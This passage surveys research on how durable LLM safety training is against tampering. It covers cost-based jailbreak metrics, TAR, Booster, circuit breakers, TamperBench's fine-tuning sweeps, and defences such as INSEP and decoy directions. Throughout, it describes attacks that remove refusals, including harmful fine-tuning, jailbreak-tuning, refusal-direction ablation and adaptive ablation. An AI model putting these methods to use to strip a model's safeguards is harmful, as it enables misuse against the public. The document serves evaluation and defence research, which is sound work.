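The scores so far ask how much harm an attacker can cause. Computer security often asks how much work it takes to break a system. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, apply this idea to attacks that vary the prompt. They let each attack make up to ten attempts at a harmful request and count the computation it uses. If R(k) is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within k attempts, and C(k) is the average computation per request up to that point, then the cost of reaching a risk threshold τ is

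cost(τ) = the smallest C(k) for which R(k) ≥ τ

The threshold τ is 50%. If the attack never reaches it, the computation required counts as infinite. Computation is measured in teraFLOPs, or trillions of arithmetic operations, because this measure does not depend on the attacker's hardware or its price.

This shows differences that a success rate would hide, since two models that both give way in the end may take very different amounts of effort. However, the ranking can still depend on the attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training:

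| Attack | Cost for Qwen3-4B | Cost with extra safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Optimising a string of characters with gradients | Infinite | 189.0 |
| Rewriting the prompt with another model | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Trying standard templates | 21.2 | 24.5 |

The extra training raised the cost of two attacks but made the gradient-based attack more effective, increasing its success rate within ten attempts from 36%, which is below the threshold, to 67%. An attacker would choose the cheapest attack, so the comparison should use the lowest figure in each column. By that measure, the extra training raised the cost by about 16%.

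An infinite cost can also be misleading. The prompt-rewriting attack succeeded on 42% of requests against one version of the Tulu 3 model, but its cost counted as infinite because 42% is below the threshold. Reporting the whole curve of risk against computation avoids this problem, just as showing the whole frontier avoids relying on one cap.

For tampering, the natural equivalent is the least computation any attack needs to reach a chosen harm score while staying under the capability-loss cap. Rosati and colleagues define resistance to fine-tuning similarly, as the fewest training steps any allowed attack needs to bring the model to a target. An evaluator can try only some of those attacks, so the least computation found is an upper bound on the true minimum, which may be much lower.

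The compute figures for tampering and prompting also measure different things, because an attacker who varies the prompt uses compute on every request, while one who tampers with a model uses it once. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. Fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on a hypothetical dataset of a million tokens would therefore need about 24,000 teraFLOPs. The prompt attack on Qwen3-4B that needs the least compute, at 21.2 teraFLOPs per request, would use that much after about 1,100 requests. After that, tampering takes less compute, and other people can download the finished model without repeating the attack. A search multiplies the first attacker's compute by the number of trials, but anyone who learns which settings worked needs only one trial. Evaluators should state whether a compute figure includes the search.

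### The argument over frontier scores

A frontier score is useful mainly because it makes claims about resistance comparable. Hossain and colleagues checked the papers that introduced four well-known defences for three common safety tests, and found that none of the tests appeared in more than one paper. Readers could not tell from those papers which defence was best. Running the same attacks on every model, with the same search budget and cap, at least puts the results on one scale.

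A frontier also keeps a broken model from counting as a successful attack, and it accounts for the tuning a real attacker would do. Fixed-setting tests don't account for this tuning, which is why TAR looked so resistant under poorly tuned attacks.

Critics can reply that the score is only partly a common scale, because it depends on the list of attacks, the budget and the cap. The results in *INSEP* support this objection for the list of attacks. LAT was nearly immune to two of the five attacks and very vulnerable to two others, so its score on a single-attack test would have depended mostly on which attack the evaluator picked. Brugere and colleagues also left harmful fine-tuning out of their composite, partly because it did not distinguish between the defences. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, every defended version of a small Llama model had a harm score within 0.07 of the undefended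 model's. Leaving this result out is sensible when the aim is to compare defences against refusal ablation, but it would be the most important result in the paper for someone deciding whether to release a model.

The attack budget can matter just as much, because a defence that holds at one budget may fail at a larger one. *A Few Steps Further* tested six defences on four models by continuing a fine-tuning attack for 3,375 steps. In all 72 runs on defended models, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, and its StrongREJECT score rose by an average of 0.372.

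Part of the answer to this criticism is that every test of resistance depends on the same choices, and fixed settings just make them less visible. A frontier is also a lower bound (measurement error aside), so the direction of its error is known. Evaluators can also check whether the budget was large enough. *A Few Steps Further* cites a rule from earlier research on adversarial attacks, which is to double the length of the attack and see whether it succeeds more often. Evaluators can do the same with the number of trials.

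This answer is convincing for a single model but weaker for comparing models. A longer search can raise either model's score, so the difference between them can move in either direction. Suppose models X and Y score 0.50 and 0.60, and a new attack raises X to 0.80 while leaving Y unchanged. Both original scores were valid lower bounds, but the ranking was wrong. An evaluator can be much more confident in the claim "an attacker can reach at least 0.60 on this model" than in "this model is more resistant than that one".

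Another objection is that once a score becomes a target, developers will train against it. For example, Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a deliberately weak fine-tuning attack on Qwen3-8B, and harm after that attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. When they ran a new search with the full-strength attack, harm was at least 0.82, so someone who saw only the first result would have wrongly thought the problem almost solved.

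The new search revealed the failure in that experiment, so the best reply is to run a new search against the finished model. A defence can learn to resist one attack with known settings fairly easily. Resisting a search that adapts to the finished model is harder, and harder still if the evaluator keeps some kinds of attack secret until then. However, this protection is limited by how varied the secret attacks are. Tuning also affects honest comparisons between defences. When Brugere and colleagues tuned five of their seven defences, with 100 trained versions of each, composite scores rose by up to 0.32 over the default settings. A defence may therefore rank below another because it was tuned less.

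The most serious objection is that no such score can prove a model is safe. Rosati and colleagues define a certificate of resistance as a minimum number of training steps that every attack in a stated family would need. A search covers a finite number of attacks, so it can disprove such a guarantee but cannot establish one. Defenders of frontier scores have to concede this, though they can fairly add that nobody has a practical alternative. Rosati and colleagues also prove that measuring how little hazardous information a model contains at release cannot provide a guarantee by itself, because it doesn't show how fast the model can learn.

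On balance, the frontier measures resistance well, and any single number taken from it is a poor substitute. If a single number is unavoidable, the most defensible is the worst harm under a cap fixed in advance, because it shows how much harm an attacker can do within a known limit and each part of it is easy to check. The area is useful as a second measure. When the two measures rank models differently, as they do for X and Y, the models have no clear order, and evaluators should report that instead of choosing one ranking.

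### What to report with the number

A reader needs enough information to tell what kind of attacker a score describes. Besides the judges, seeds and new test prompts that the protocol in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* asks for, the evaluator should give at least:

- the kinds of attack, which parts of the model they could change, and whether they could rescale or otherwise prepare the weights first
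- the training algorithm, the length of each attack, the number of trials and how many of them met the cap
- the cap, the rest of the frontier, and the most harmful trial just above the cap
- the harm score and capability of the defended model before any attack
- the result of the same search on the undefended model

*A Few Steps Further* includes an undefended model in every comparison, which changes what the results mean. On Llama 3.1 with the largest training steps, the six defended models ended with harm scores between 0.515 and 0.527. The undefended model ended at 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference, although their scores alone could suggest moderate resistance. On the Zephyr model, a defence called VAA kept harm at or below 0.069. This result is less impressive because the defended model started with a capability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended one.

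For the invented model X, a short report might read: "Of 120 trials across three attacks, 70 met the 10% cap, and the highest harm score among them was 0.50. One trial reached 0.90 with a 12% capability loss. The same search on the undefended model reached 0.85 under the 10% cap." A developer who saw only the 0.50 would think the defence removed much of the risk. The second sentence shows that an attacker who accepts two more points of capability loss can restore almost all of that risk.

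## Refusal training tested by fine-tuning sweeps

Ordinary refusal training includes nothing to stop later training from reversing it. Several research groups have tried to harden models against this before release, and their models are a good test of whether safety training can last.

### How developers harden a model

The best-known method is TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which trains a model against simulated attacks. The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard, then repeats three steps many times:

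1. Copy the model and run a short fine-tuning attack on the copy.
2. Measure how much of the safeguard the attack removed.
3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would remove less, while keeping its behaviour on harmless text.

Write θ for the original weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. TAR looks for the θ that minimises

λ₁ × E[T(attack(θ))] + λ₂ × R(θ)

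Here T penalises unsafe behaviour in the attacked copy, and E averages that penalty over the simulated attacks. R penalises the original model's loss of ability on harmless text, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two penalties. The objective has two levels because attack(θ) is the result of another optimisation, in which a simulated attacker trains the model towards harmful behaviour. On the outer level, the developer searches for starting weights from which that training fails.

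The penalty T depends on the safeguard. For refusals, it is low when the attacked copy still assigns a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer. For hazardous knowledge, it is low when the attacked copy's predictions on hazardous text are close to random. TAR uses this second penalty because maximizing the attacker's training error instead disrupted only the first few steps of an attack.

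Each simulated attack lasts 64 steps, and tracing the effect of every starting weight through all of them would take too much computation. As a shortcut, TAR computes which change would make the attacked copy safer and applies that change to the original.

The results depend heavily on the balance between the penalties. In a version of TAR that protects against hazardous biology, quadrupling λ₁ lowered the average post-attack score on the hazardous-knowledge exam from 39.9% to 35.2%. It also lowered the model's pre-attack general knowledge score from 62.5% to 54.7%, while the undefended model scored 67.3%.

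Booster, a related defence, simulates only one step of harmful fine-tuning. If h(θ) is the error of a model with weights θ in predicting harmful answers, and θ′ is the weights after that step, Booster adds a penalty proportional to h(θ) − h(θ′). This difference is 0.8 if the step cuts the error from 3.0 to 2.2, but only 0.1 if the step cuts it to 2.9. The penalty therefore favours weights from which harmful fine-tuning makes slow progress.

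Circuit breakers do not simulate an attacker at all. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reasoned that a model has to pass through certain internal states to write a harmful answer, whichever attack got it started. Their method, representation rerouting, changes those states so that the answer breaks down. Let r₀ be the original model's activations on a harmful text and r the new model's. The rerouting penalty is

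max(0, cos(r, r₀))

The cosine is 1 when the old and new activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, at which point the penalty disappears. A second penalty keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting penalty and ends with equal weight on both.

Latent adversarial training, or LAT, also works on activations. During training, an optimiser looks for a small disturbance δ to the activations that makes the model as likely as possible to answer harmfully. The developer then trains the model to refuse despite it:

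minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, δ), where δ is no larger than ε

L is the model's error in producing the desired refusal, and ε limits the size of the disturbance. A model that refuses under the worst disturbance within that limit might also refuse under attacks that nobody thought of. But fine-tuning can shift activations by much more than ε, so LAT doesn't guarantee that the model will still refuse after fine-tuning.

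Circuit breakers did well in the tests they were designed for. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Zou and colleagues reduced the average rate of compliance with harmful requests from 38.1% to 3.8% over nine attacks and a test without any attack, with little change in general ability. The attacks varied the prompt or manipulated the model's inputs and activations, but did not fine-tune the model. Even for these kinds of attack, the result may be too optimistic. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported that a modified attack on the model's internal inputs succeeded every time.

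### The dispute over TAR

TAR's developers first claimed that it resisted 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues disproved this by rerunning the original 1,000-step attacks with new random seeds. Another small change, replacing the original training software with a widely used library, made attacks on both TAR and RepNoise more consistent and generally more successful. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, also largely broke TAR, as TAR's developers had already found.

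The original paper reported the LoRA result, but its headline figure was an average over 28 attacks. Only two of them used LoRA, so the failure had little effect on the average. Twenty were variations of one fine-tuning attack on one dataset, so the test was less varied than the number of attacks suggests.

Qi and colleagues also found a problem that required no tampering. The first public TAR model scored near 25% on the hazardous-biology exam in the exam's standard format, but above 45% when they put the questions in the model's usual chat format. A later version fixed this but was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

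TAR's developers accepted much of the criticism and traced two of the problems to their own experiments. The data they used to preserve harmless abilities contained a significant amount of hazardous material, which explained the effect of the chat format. A bug in a software library had also overridden their choice of seeds, so the test attacks presented examples only in orders already used to train the defence. After fixing the bug, they too saw results vary at 1,000 steps.

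The revised version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* claims resistance to hundreds of steps instead of thousands. It averages results over 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long, with three seeds each. After these attacks, the TAR model scored 35.2% on hazardous biology, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and between 61% and 66% for four other unlearning methods. The difference is substantial, and the developers found the resistance at 500 steps consistent across seeds. However, the 35.2% figure is an average reported by the team that built the defence, and the revised paper again reports uneven resistance to LoRA and similar methods.

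An early version of TAR was vulnerable to an unseen two-stage attack that trained the model on harmless text and then on hazardous text. The attack raised the model's hazardous-biology score to 58.7%. When TAR's developers added a shorter version of this attack to those simulated in training, the score after the full-length attack was only 29.7%. They see this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses one at a time. That is reasonable while the model is still in development, but after release an attacker can look for a weakness that nobody patched.

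This whole dispute was about hazardous knowledge. Qi and colleagues did not test the version of TAR that protects refusals, because its developers had reported only a marginal benefit. The revised paper gives these results for refusals, averaged over five fine-tuning attacks:

| Model and defence | Conversation score before attack (out of 10) | Harmful requests that succeeded after attack |
|---|---|---|
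| Llama-3-8B, ordinary refusal training | 8.1 | 72.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | 8.0 | 84.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, TAR | 6.3 | 63.9% |
| Llama-2-7B, RepNoise | 6.2 | 74.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, training against prompt attacks | 6.0 | 78.3% |

Only the first three rows can be compared directly, because the last two use other base models. TAR reduced the success rate by 8.6 percentage points and made the model noticeably worse at conversation. The model with circuit breakers ended up more compliant than the one with ordinary refusal training, even though it had been far safer against prompts. Resistance to one kind of attack evidently doesn't reliably predict resistance to another.

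### What TamperBench tested

The developers of these defences tested them with attacks they chose themselves, mostly using settings fixed in advance. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues instead searched for the attack settings that worked best against each model. They tested 21 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Sixteen were Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with no added defence, and the other five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the defences' developers had hardened and published.

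The suite has nine attacks:

- fine-tuning on harmless data, in a full version and a LoRA version
- fine-tuning on harmful data, also in a full version and a LoRA version
- harmful fine-tuning in another language
- three kinds of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to give way to a particular jailbreak
- an attack on the model's internal representations while it runs

Each of the eight fine-tuning attacks ran for 40 trials on each model, for a total of 6,720 trials. The attack on internal representations used one fixed configuration. The results below are the highest StrongREJECT scores under the 10% capability-loss cap.

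Every model's worst score was above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90, so an attacker could turn any of them into an assistant that answered most harmful requests in detail while keeping most of its general knowledge.

The choice of attack made little difference. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most harmful attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. Plain harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 in its full version and 0.81 with LoRA. The weakest of the harmful fine-tuning attacks still averaged 0.76. An attacker would gain little from using anything more sophisticated than plain harmful fine-tuning, and a defence that stops only one of these attacks would leave several others that work about as well.

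### Comparing models with and without safety training

The sixteen undefended models in TamperBench form eight pairs, four from Qwen, three from Llama and one from Mistral. Each pair has a base model, with only pre-training or something close to it, and a version that the developer trained further as an assistant. That further training normally includes refusal training. If refusals were durable, the assistant should remain much safer than the base model after both were attacked.

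The Qwen results slightly supported this. Qwen3-4B's worst score was 0.85 and its average over the malicious attacks was 0.76, compared with 0.89 and 0.84 for its base model. After those attacks, it refused 15% of harmful requests, while the base model refused 9%. Its answers were also somewhat less specific and less convincing, so refusals explain only part of the gap. At 8 billion parameters, the difference in refusals almost disappeared (11% and 10%).

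The Llama models showed the opposite effect. After the attacks, the assistant versions were more harmful than the base models, clearly at 1 billion parameters but only slightly at 3 and 8 billion. At 8 billion, both versions refused 10% of requests, but the assistant wrote slightly better answers. Developers train assistants both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. Here, the ability to follow instructions survived the attacks much better than the ability to refuse, and it made the tampered model more useful to an attacker.

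These comparisons do not isolate refusal training, because the assistant and the base model differ in many ways. Some base models also refuse before any attack. Hossain and colleagues read ten responses from the untampered Qwen3-4B base model, and four were refusals. Still, if refusal training left much lasting protection, at least one model family should show it, but the largest differences in the worst score are only a few hundredths.

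Scores after an attack are also hard to interpret without the starting scores. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 0.90, among the highest in the test, but it had scored 0.64 before any tampering. Much of the final score reflects safety training that was already weak, so it is little evidence of how easily an attacker can remove strong safety training.

### Larger models

Most people who worry about misuse worry about models much larger than 8 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues ran preliminary searches of 30 trials on two larger ones:

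| Attack | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful LoRA fine-tuning, Qwen3 | 0.81 (8B) | 0.86 (32B) |
| Harmful LoRA fine-tuning, Llama 3 | 0.83 (8B) | 0.93 (70B) |
| Jailbreak-tuning, Qwen3 | 0.89 (8B) | 0.88 (32B) |

The results show no sign that larger models are better protected. Larger models' higher scores do not show that they are easier to tamper with, because StrongREJECT gives higher scores to detailed and convincing answers, which larger models write better. Two models and two kinds of attack are also a small sample. Still, the searches were short, so the scores are lower bounds on what these attacks could achieve.

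### The five published defences

The five hardened Llama models were trained with TAR, circuit breakers, LAT, ReFAT and CRL. ReFAT simulates refusal ablation during training. CRL (contrastive representation learning) builds on circuit breakers by grouping the model's representations of harmful requests together and separating them from those of harmless requests.

Four of the defenses made almost no difference to refusals. After the malicious attacks, the models with circuit breakers, LAT, ReFAT and CRL refused between about 9% and 13% of harmful requests, while the undefended model refused 10%. CRL helped somewhat when the fine-tuning data were harmless. Its average harm score after those attacks was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model.

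TAR was the exception, because the search reduced its protection of refusals without eliminating it. The TAR model refused 38% of harmful requests after the malicious attacks, and its worst score was 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88. The difference was larger on the version of StrongREJECT that uses a small fine-tuned judge, where the TAR model averaged 0.41 and the undefended model averaged 0.76.

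The defended model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended one. Few developers would release a model that weak, and few users would choose it. The low score also makes the safety result hard to interpret, since a model that struggles with ordinary questions will tend to write poor answers to harmful ones. Weak ability cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the model also refused more often.

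### Seven defences rebuilt from their papers

Tests of published models alone cannot show whether a defence failed because of its method or because of the particular model. Hossain and colleagues therefore wrote or adapted code for seven defences, applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and ran the same attacks and searches on all 21 resulting models.

| Defence | What it does | Result after malicious attacks |
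|---|---|---|
| Booster | Slows the progress of a simulated harmful step | Average harm within 0.04 of undefended* |
| CRL | Groups representations of harmful requests | Within 0.04* |
| RSN-Tune | Trains refusals into neurons that general tasks do not need | Within 0.04* |
| SDD | Trains fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful requests | Within 0.04* |
| TAR | Trains against simulated attacks | 0.79 against 0.85 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no effect on the other two |
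| CTRL | Rewrites training data into more predictable text | At least 0.70, with severe capability loss on Llama |
| T-Vaccine | Trains selected layers under harmful disturbances | At least 0.70, with severe capability loss on Llama |

*On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to between 7% and 9%, no better than guessing. The CTRL model often repeated the answer to an example question in the prompt instead of answering the new one. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did similar damage, so the data or the training settings probably caused it, rather than CTRL's own method.

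The rebuilt defences might have been faulty, so Hossain and colleagues checked most of them in settings closer to the original papers and found some protection. For example, Booster reduced harm after a LoRA attack on an older Llama model from 0.18 to 0.03, and T-Vaccine roughly reproduced a published result. RSN-Tune showed no benefit in these checks, but its original code showed none either.

CRL's developers wanted to stop attacks on a model's inputs, and RSN-Tune addresses accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning. Their failure against a determined attacker does not refute those narrower claims, but a developer cannot use either defence as evidence that an open-weight model will keep refusing harmful requests.

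### Searching for better defences

Defences also have settings, and those used in a paper may work poorly on a new model. If attackers can tune their attacks, a fair test should let defenders tune their defences too. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster and a simplified version of TAR that simulates only one step of an attack.

They first created a weakened LoRA attack, limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful data, and searched for its most harmful settings on each undefended model. They then fixed those settings, ran 30 trials of each defence, and kept the version that left the least harm. Finally, they searched again for the best attack on each tuned defence, at both weakened and full strength.

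Tuning the defences helped against the weakened attack. On Qwen3-8B, Booster cut harm from 0.56 to 0.07, and on the Llama-3-8B base model from 0.56 to 0.41. The simplified TAR cut harm from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In five of six cases, the tuned defence also did less damage to the model than the default one. With Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the loss on MMLU-Pro shrank from 14 points to 8.

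The 0.07 result is worth taking seriously because the evaluators searched again after tuning, so Booster had to resist the best weakened attack they could find, not just the one it had trained against. Booster seems to have protected that model, but only within a narrow limit.

Against the full-strength attack, harm was 0.82 or higher for every defence, tuned or not. The full version of TAR may resist attacks better, because it simulates attacks of 64 steps and its developers found that longer simulated attacks gave longer resistance. Nobody has yet run the same tuning experiment on that version, which would take far more computation.

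### Raising the cost or preventing removal

None of these defences prevents an attacker from removing a model's refusals. A more modest aim is to make removal take more effort. Qi and colleagues accept that TAR and RepNoise may do this in some cases. TAR's developers make the same argument, but add that attackers can eventually get past any such defence.

Whether a defence against fine-tuning is worthwhile depends on how much it raises an attacker's costs. Suppose it makes four out of five attempts fail at random. An attacker would then need five runs on average instead of one. At $20 a run, in line with the estimate from Casper and colleagues, the average cost would rise to $100. This might deter the merely curious, but hardly anyone with a serious plan. The attacker also pays only once, however many people use the tampered model.

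The defender does far more work than the attacker. TAR's training for hazardous knowledge ran 750 updates, each with a simulated attack of 64 steps, for a total of 48,000 attack steps. The resulting model resisted attacks of about 500 steps fairly consistently. The steps are not all the same size, so the ratio between these counts is only rough. The extra work could still be worthwhile for a developer who spends millions on training a model, if the protection lasted and the model stayed useful.

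A defence that works only against a limited attacker is more useful where someone can enforce the limits. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers can restrict the number of steps and screen the data for harmful examples. Its customers would then be in much the same position as the weakened attacker, and a defence like the tuned Booster could be useful. Nobody can impose a limit of 64 steps on someone who has downloaded the weights, but the defence could still help people who fine-tune an open model on data that happen to include a few harmful examples.

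TamperBench reports the greatest harm reached within a fixed budget and was not designed to measure how much work an attack takes. A defence could double the work an attacker needs and still get the same score as no defence at all. The trials in a search already differ in length, so evaluators could also use them to report how much work it takes to reach a chosen harm score.

A measure of the effort needed to get past refusal training would have to cover more than fine-tuning, because an attacker will choose whichever method takes the least effort. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* found that simple attacks without any fine-tuning could bypass two defences built to withstand fine-tuning, although one of them, TAR, held up better than the other.

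## Defences against direct edits that remove refusal

Refusal ablation works because refusal in many chat models depends heavily on a few directions in the activations. Someone can estimate one of these directions by comparing the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, then stop the model from using it while leaving most of its other abilities intact.

Researchers dispute whether a single direction controls refusal. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that one largely does. Brugere and colleagues summarise two later findings. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found several directions that affect refusal independently, and interpreted them as separate mechanisms. Joad and colleagues (2026) also found different directions for different kinds of refusal, but pushing a model along any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing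 harmless ones. The directions may therefore affect how a model refuses more than whether it refuses.

Protecting one direction is not enough if an attacker can disable refusal by removing others. For example, circuit breakers withstood an attack that removed one direction but failed against an attack that removed several. On undefended models, Brugere and colleagues found no advantage in removing several directions. Average harm was 0.42 with that attack and 0.46 with the simplest attack on one direction. Removing extra directions may help mainly when a defender has protected the most obvious one.

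### Training refusal to survive the edit

One approach is to simulate the edit during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. ReFAT (refusal feature adversarial training) applies the simulated edit at random, while ART (abliteration-resistant tuning) applies it at the layer where it does the most damage. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* introduced ART as an addition to defences against fine-tuning, and reports that it made both refusal ablation and fine-tuning less successful. However, *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reports that between 49% and 68% of attempts still succeeded when ART's developers tested it against variants of refusal ablation.

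The weakness of this approach is that the model learns to resist the edits used in training, and an attacker can use a different one. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, tested a published Llama-3-8B model trained with ReFAT. After standard refusal ablation, it complied with 4.4% of harmful requests, compared with 85.1% for the undefended model. They then used Heretic, which automatically searches over the edit's settings, and the ReFAT model's compliance rose to 85.3%. ReFAT also made the model less useful. Before any attack, it answered 60.4% of harmless requests that sound harmful, while the undefended model answered 94.8%.

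### Making the direction hard to estimate

INSEP, the defence that Brugere and colleagues introduced in November 2026, targets the attacker's estimate of the direction. Each request gets a number for how far its activations extend along the estimated refusal direction. If these numbers are very different for harmful and harmless requests, the direction is easy to find. INSEP measures the difference as

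separability = (harmful average − harmless average)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance)

Suppose the averages are 3 and 1 and each variance is 0.5. The separability is 2²/1, or 4. If training moves the averages to 2.1 and 1.9 without changing the variances, the separability falls to 0.04. Dividing by the variances prevents the model from lowering the separability just by shrinking all its activations.

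At each training step, INSEP takes 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, picks the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart, and adjusts the model to make them harder to tell apart. It re-estimates the direction each time, as an attacker would. Three other penalties preserve the model's refusals, its ordinary answers, and its refusals when someone else has written a compliant opening for its answer.

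Brugere and colleagues checked the effect on Llama-3.2-1B. Before training, a random harmful request lay further along the estimated direction than a random harmless one 99.7% of the time. After training, this fell to 48.8%, about chance. The model must still distinguish the two kinds of request to refuse only the harmful ones, and another direction separated them almost perfectly. But an edit along that direction produced a harm score of only 0.036, compared with 0.395 on the undefended model. Evidently, a direction can separate harmful requests from harmless ones even if refusal doesn't depend on it.

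### INSEP against six other defences

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, training each defence with three seeds. They used five attacks. The first two remove a single direction in slightly different ways, and the third removes several directions. The fourth is Heretic, with 200 trials. The fifth is prefilling, which supplies the opening words of a compliant answer without changing the weights. The researchers ran the first three attacks with three seeds on every trained model.

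The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. The composite score combines average harm after the attacks with the defended model's behaviour and general knowledge, and a higher score is better.

| Defence | Harm under Heretic | Average harm, five attacks | Answers that address the question | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.171 | 0.075 | 99.5% | 0.865 |
| ART | 0.598 | 0.351 | 96.6% | 0.607 |
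| Booster | 0.770 | 0.382 | 98.4% | 0.552 |
| LAT | 0.862 | 0.355 | 83.3% | 0.533 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.504 | 98.7% | 0.470 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.909 | 0.517 | 98.7% | 0.459 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.048 | 0.063 | 52.7% | 0.419 |
| ReFAT | 0.847 | 0.696 | 98.8% | 0.292 |

INSEP's composite averaged 0.799 over the eight models. Circuit breakers came next with 0.563, and the undefended models scored 0.469. INSEP's lead grew when Brugere and colleagues used the most harmful attack on each model instead of the average. INSEP then scored 0.741, and ART, the next best, scored 0.403.

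The protection varied between models. On Mistral-7B, average harm with INSEP was still 0.29. On Phi-4, the refusal rate for harmless requests rose from about 10% to 22%, which many users would notice.

INSEP's developers ran this comparison and had to rebuild ReFAT, ART and refusal aliases from the published descriptions. A faulty copy would make a competing defence look weaker than it is. Their version of ReFAT did worse on average than no defence, whereas the published ReFAT model that Muhamed and colleagues tested resisted standard ablation well. The difference may come from the teams' use of different base models rather than from the rebuilding, but it still makes ReFAT's low rank less certain.

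### Low harm from broken models

Refusal aliases gave the lowest average harm of the defences on Qwen2.5-7B, but nearly half of that model's answers did not address the question. The effect was stronger on Gemma-2-2B, where harm fell as low as 0.007 and only 17% of answers were on topic.

Brugere and colleagues produced the same effect with INSEP by dropping the penalty that preserves ordinary answers. Without it, Qwen2.5-7B often wrote incoherent text, so its composite score fell from 0.878 to 0.486 even though average harm appeared to improve, falling from 0.056 to 0.031.

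Evasive answers are harder to classify. With ART, Llama-3.2-1B often responded to harmful requests by saying that it did not understand but was happy to help. To test whether the model would go on to comply, Brugere and colleagues followed up on 163 such replies by asking it to continue or repeating the request. It never gave a harmful answer. The evasions did protect against misuse, but the model also gave them in response to harmless requests, which made it less useful.

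### Searching over the defences' settings

Brugere and colleagues also tuned five of the seven defences on Qwen2.5-7B, training 100 versions of each. Running all five attacks on every version would have taken too long, so the optimiser used a score based on only two attacks (prefilling and one of the single-direction edits), along with measures of behaviour and knowledge.

Tuning improved the rival defences considerably. The best version of circuit breakers had a composite score of 0.763, up from 0.459 with default settings, and the best version of refusal aliases scored 0.743. Both still scored below INSEP with its default settings, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain INSEP's whole lead. However, each tuned result comes from a single training run.

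The search also rewarded defences for resisting the attacks it measured. The tuned circuit-breaker model had a harm score of at most 0.031 under four attacks, but 0.824 under the remaining single-direction edit, which was not used in the optimisation. Its composite would be about 0.16 if it used the worst attack instead of the average. INSEP also had this problem. The version that the optimiser ranked first had a composite of 0.811, worse than the default, because harm under the same unseen attack rose to 0.308. The version ranked third reached 0.949.

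### Refusal aliases and decoys

*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) describes a way to hide the refusal signal without further training. The method replaces the activations that normally trigger refusal with random patterns, or aliases, and adjusts later parts of the model to read those patterns correctly. An attacker who looks for the usual signal should find mostly noise.

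Truong measured refusal with a score that is higher when a model refuses more. After standard ablation, aliases raised the score from 5.7 to 7.8 on Llama-3-8B. The model's MMLU score fell by less than half a percentage point. On Gemma-2-9B, aliases raised the refusal score from −16.0 to −1.3, but the unattacked model scored 7.1, so the attack still removed much of the refusal. Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 56.2% to 33.6%. These tests used only standard ablation. In the broader comparison by Brugere and colleagues, the defence's average composite score was 0.378, below that of the undefended models.

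Muhamed and colleagues leave the refusal signal in place and add a stronger decoy signal to mislead the attacker. Their method, Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO), takes over a few neurons that contribute little to the model. On harmful requests, these neurons add a large signal at right angles to the refusal direction. An attacker who compares harmful and harmless requests then finds mostly the decoy.

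Suppose the refusal signal has a strength of 1 and the decoy a strength of 10. The cosine between the attacker's estimate and the true refusal direction is

1 / √(1² + 10²) ≈ 0.10

A perfect estimate would have a cosine of 1. In this example, an attacker who removes the estimated direction destroys the decoy and leaves nearly all of the refusal signal.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DDO reduced the success rate of standard ablation from 85.1% to 1.8%, and Heretic's from 88.7% to 18%. MMLU fell by 1.3 points, and the conversation score fell from 7.89 to 7.38 out of 10. With DDO, standard ablation also succeeded less than 10% of the time on models from five other families. DDO took about two minutes on one data-centre chip for each choice of settings, whereas the trained defences took between 1 and 15 hours.

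The protection was much weaker against an attacker who adapted. Muhamed and colleagues simulated someone who estimates a direction, removes it, and then looks again for what remains. Over eight rounds, the highest success rate was 65% against a version of DDO with more varied decoys, 58% against RepBend (a trained defence that reshapes how a model represents harmful requests), 60% against ReFAT and 75% against circuit breakers. These rates are well below what the attacker would achieve against an undefended model, but none of the defended models refused reliably.

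More varied decoys can also make some attacks more effective. In one test, dividing the decoys into four groups cut the success rate of an attack on sixteen directions from 5% to 2%, but raised the single-direction attack's rate from 10% to 27%. The total strength of the decoys is limited, so covering more directions makes each decoy weaker, and a defender has to guess which attack to prepare for.

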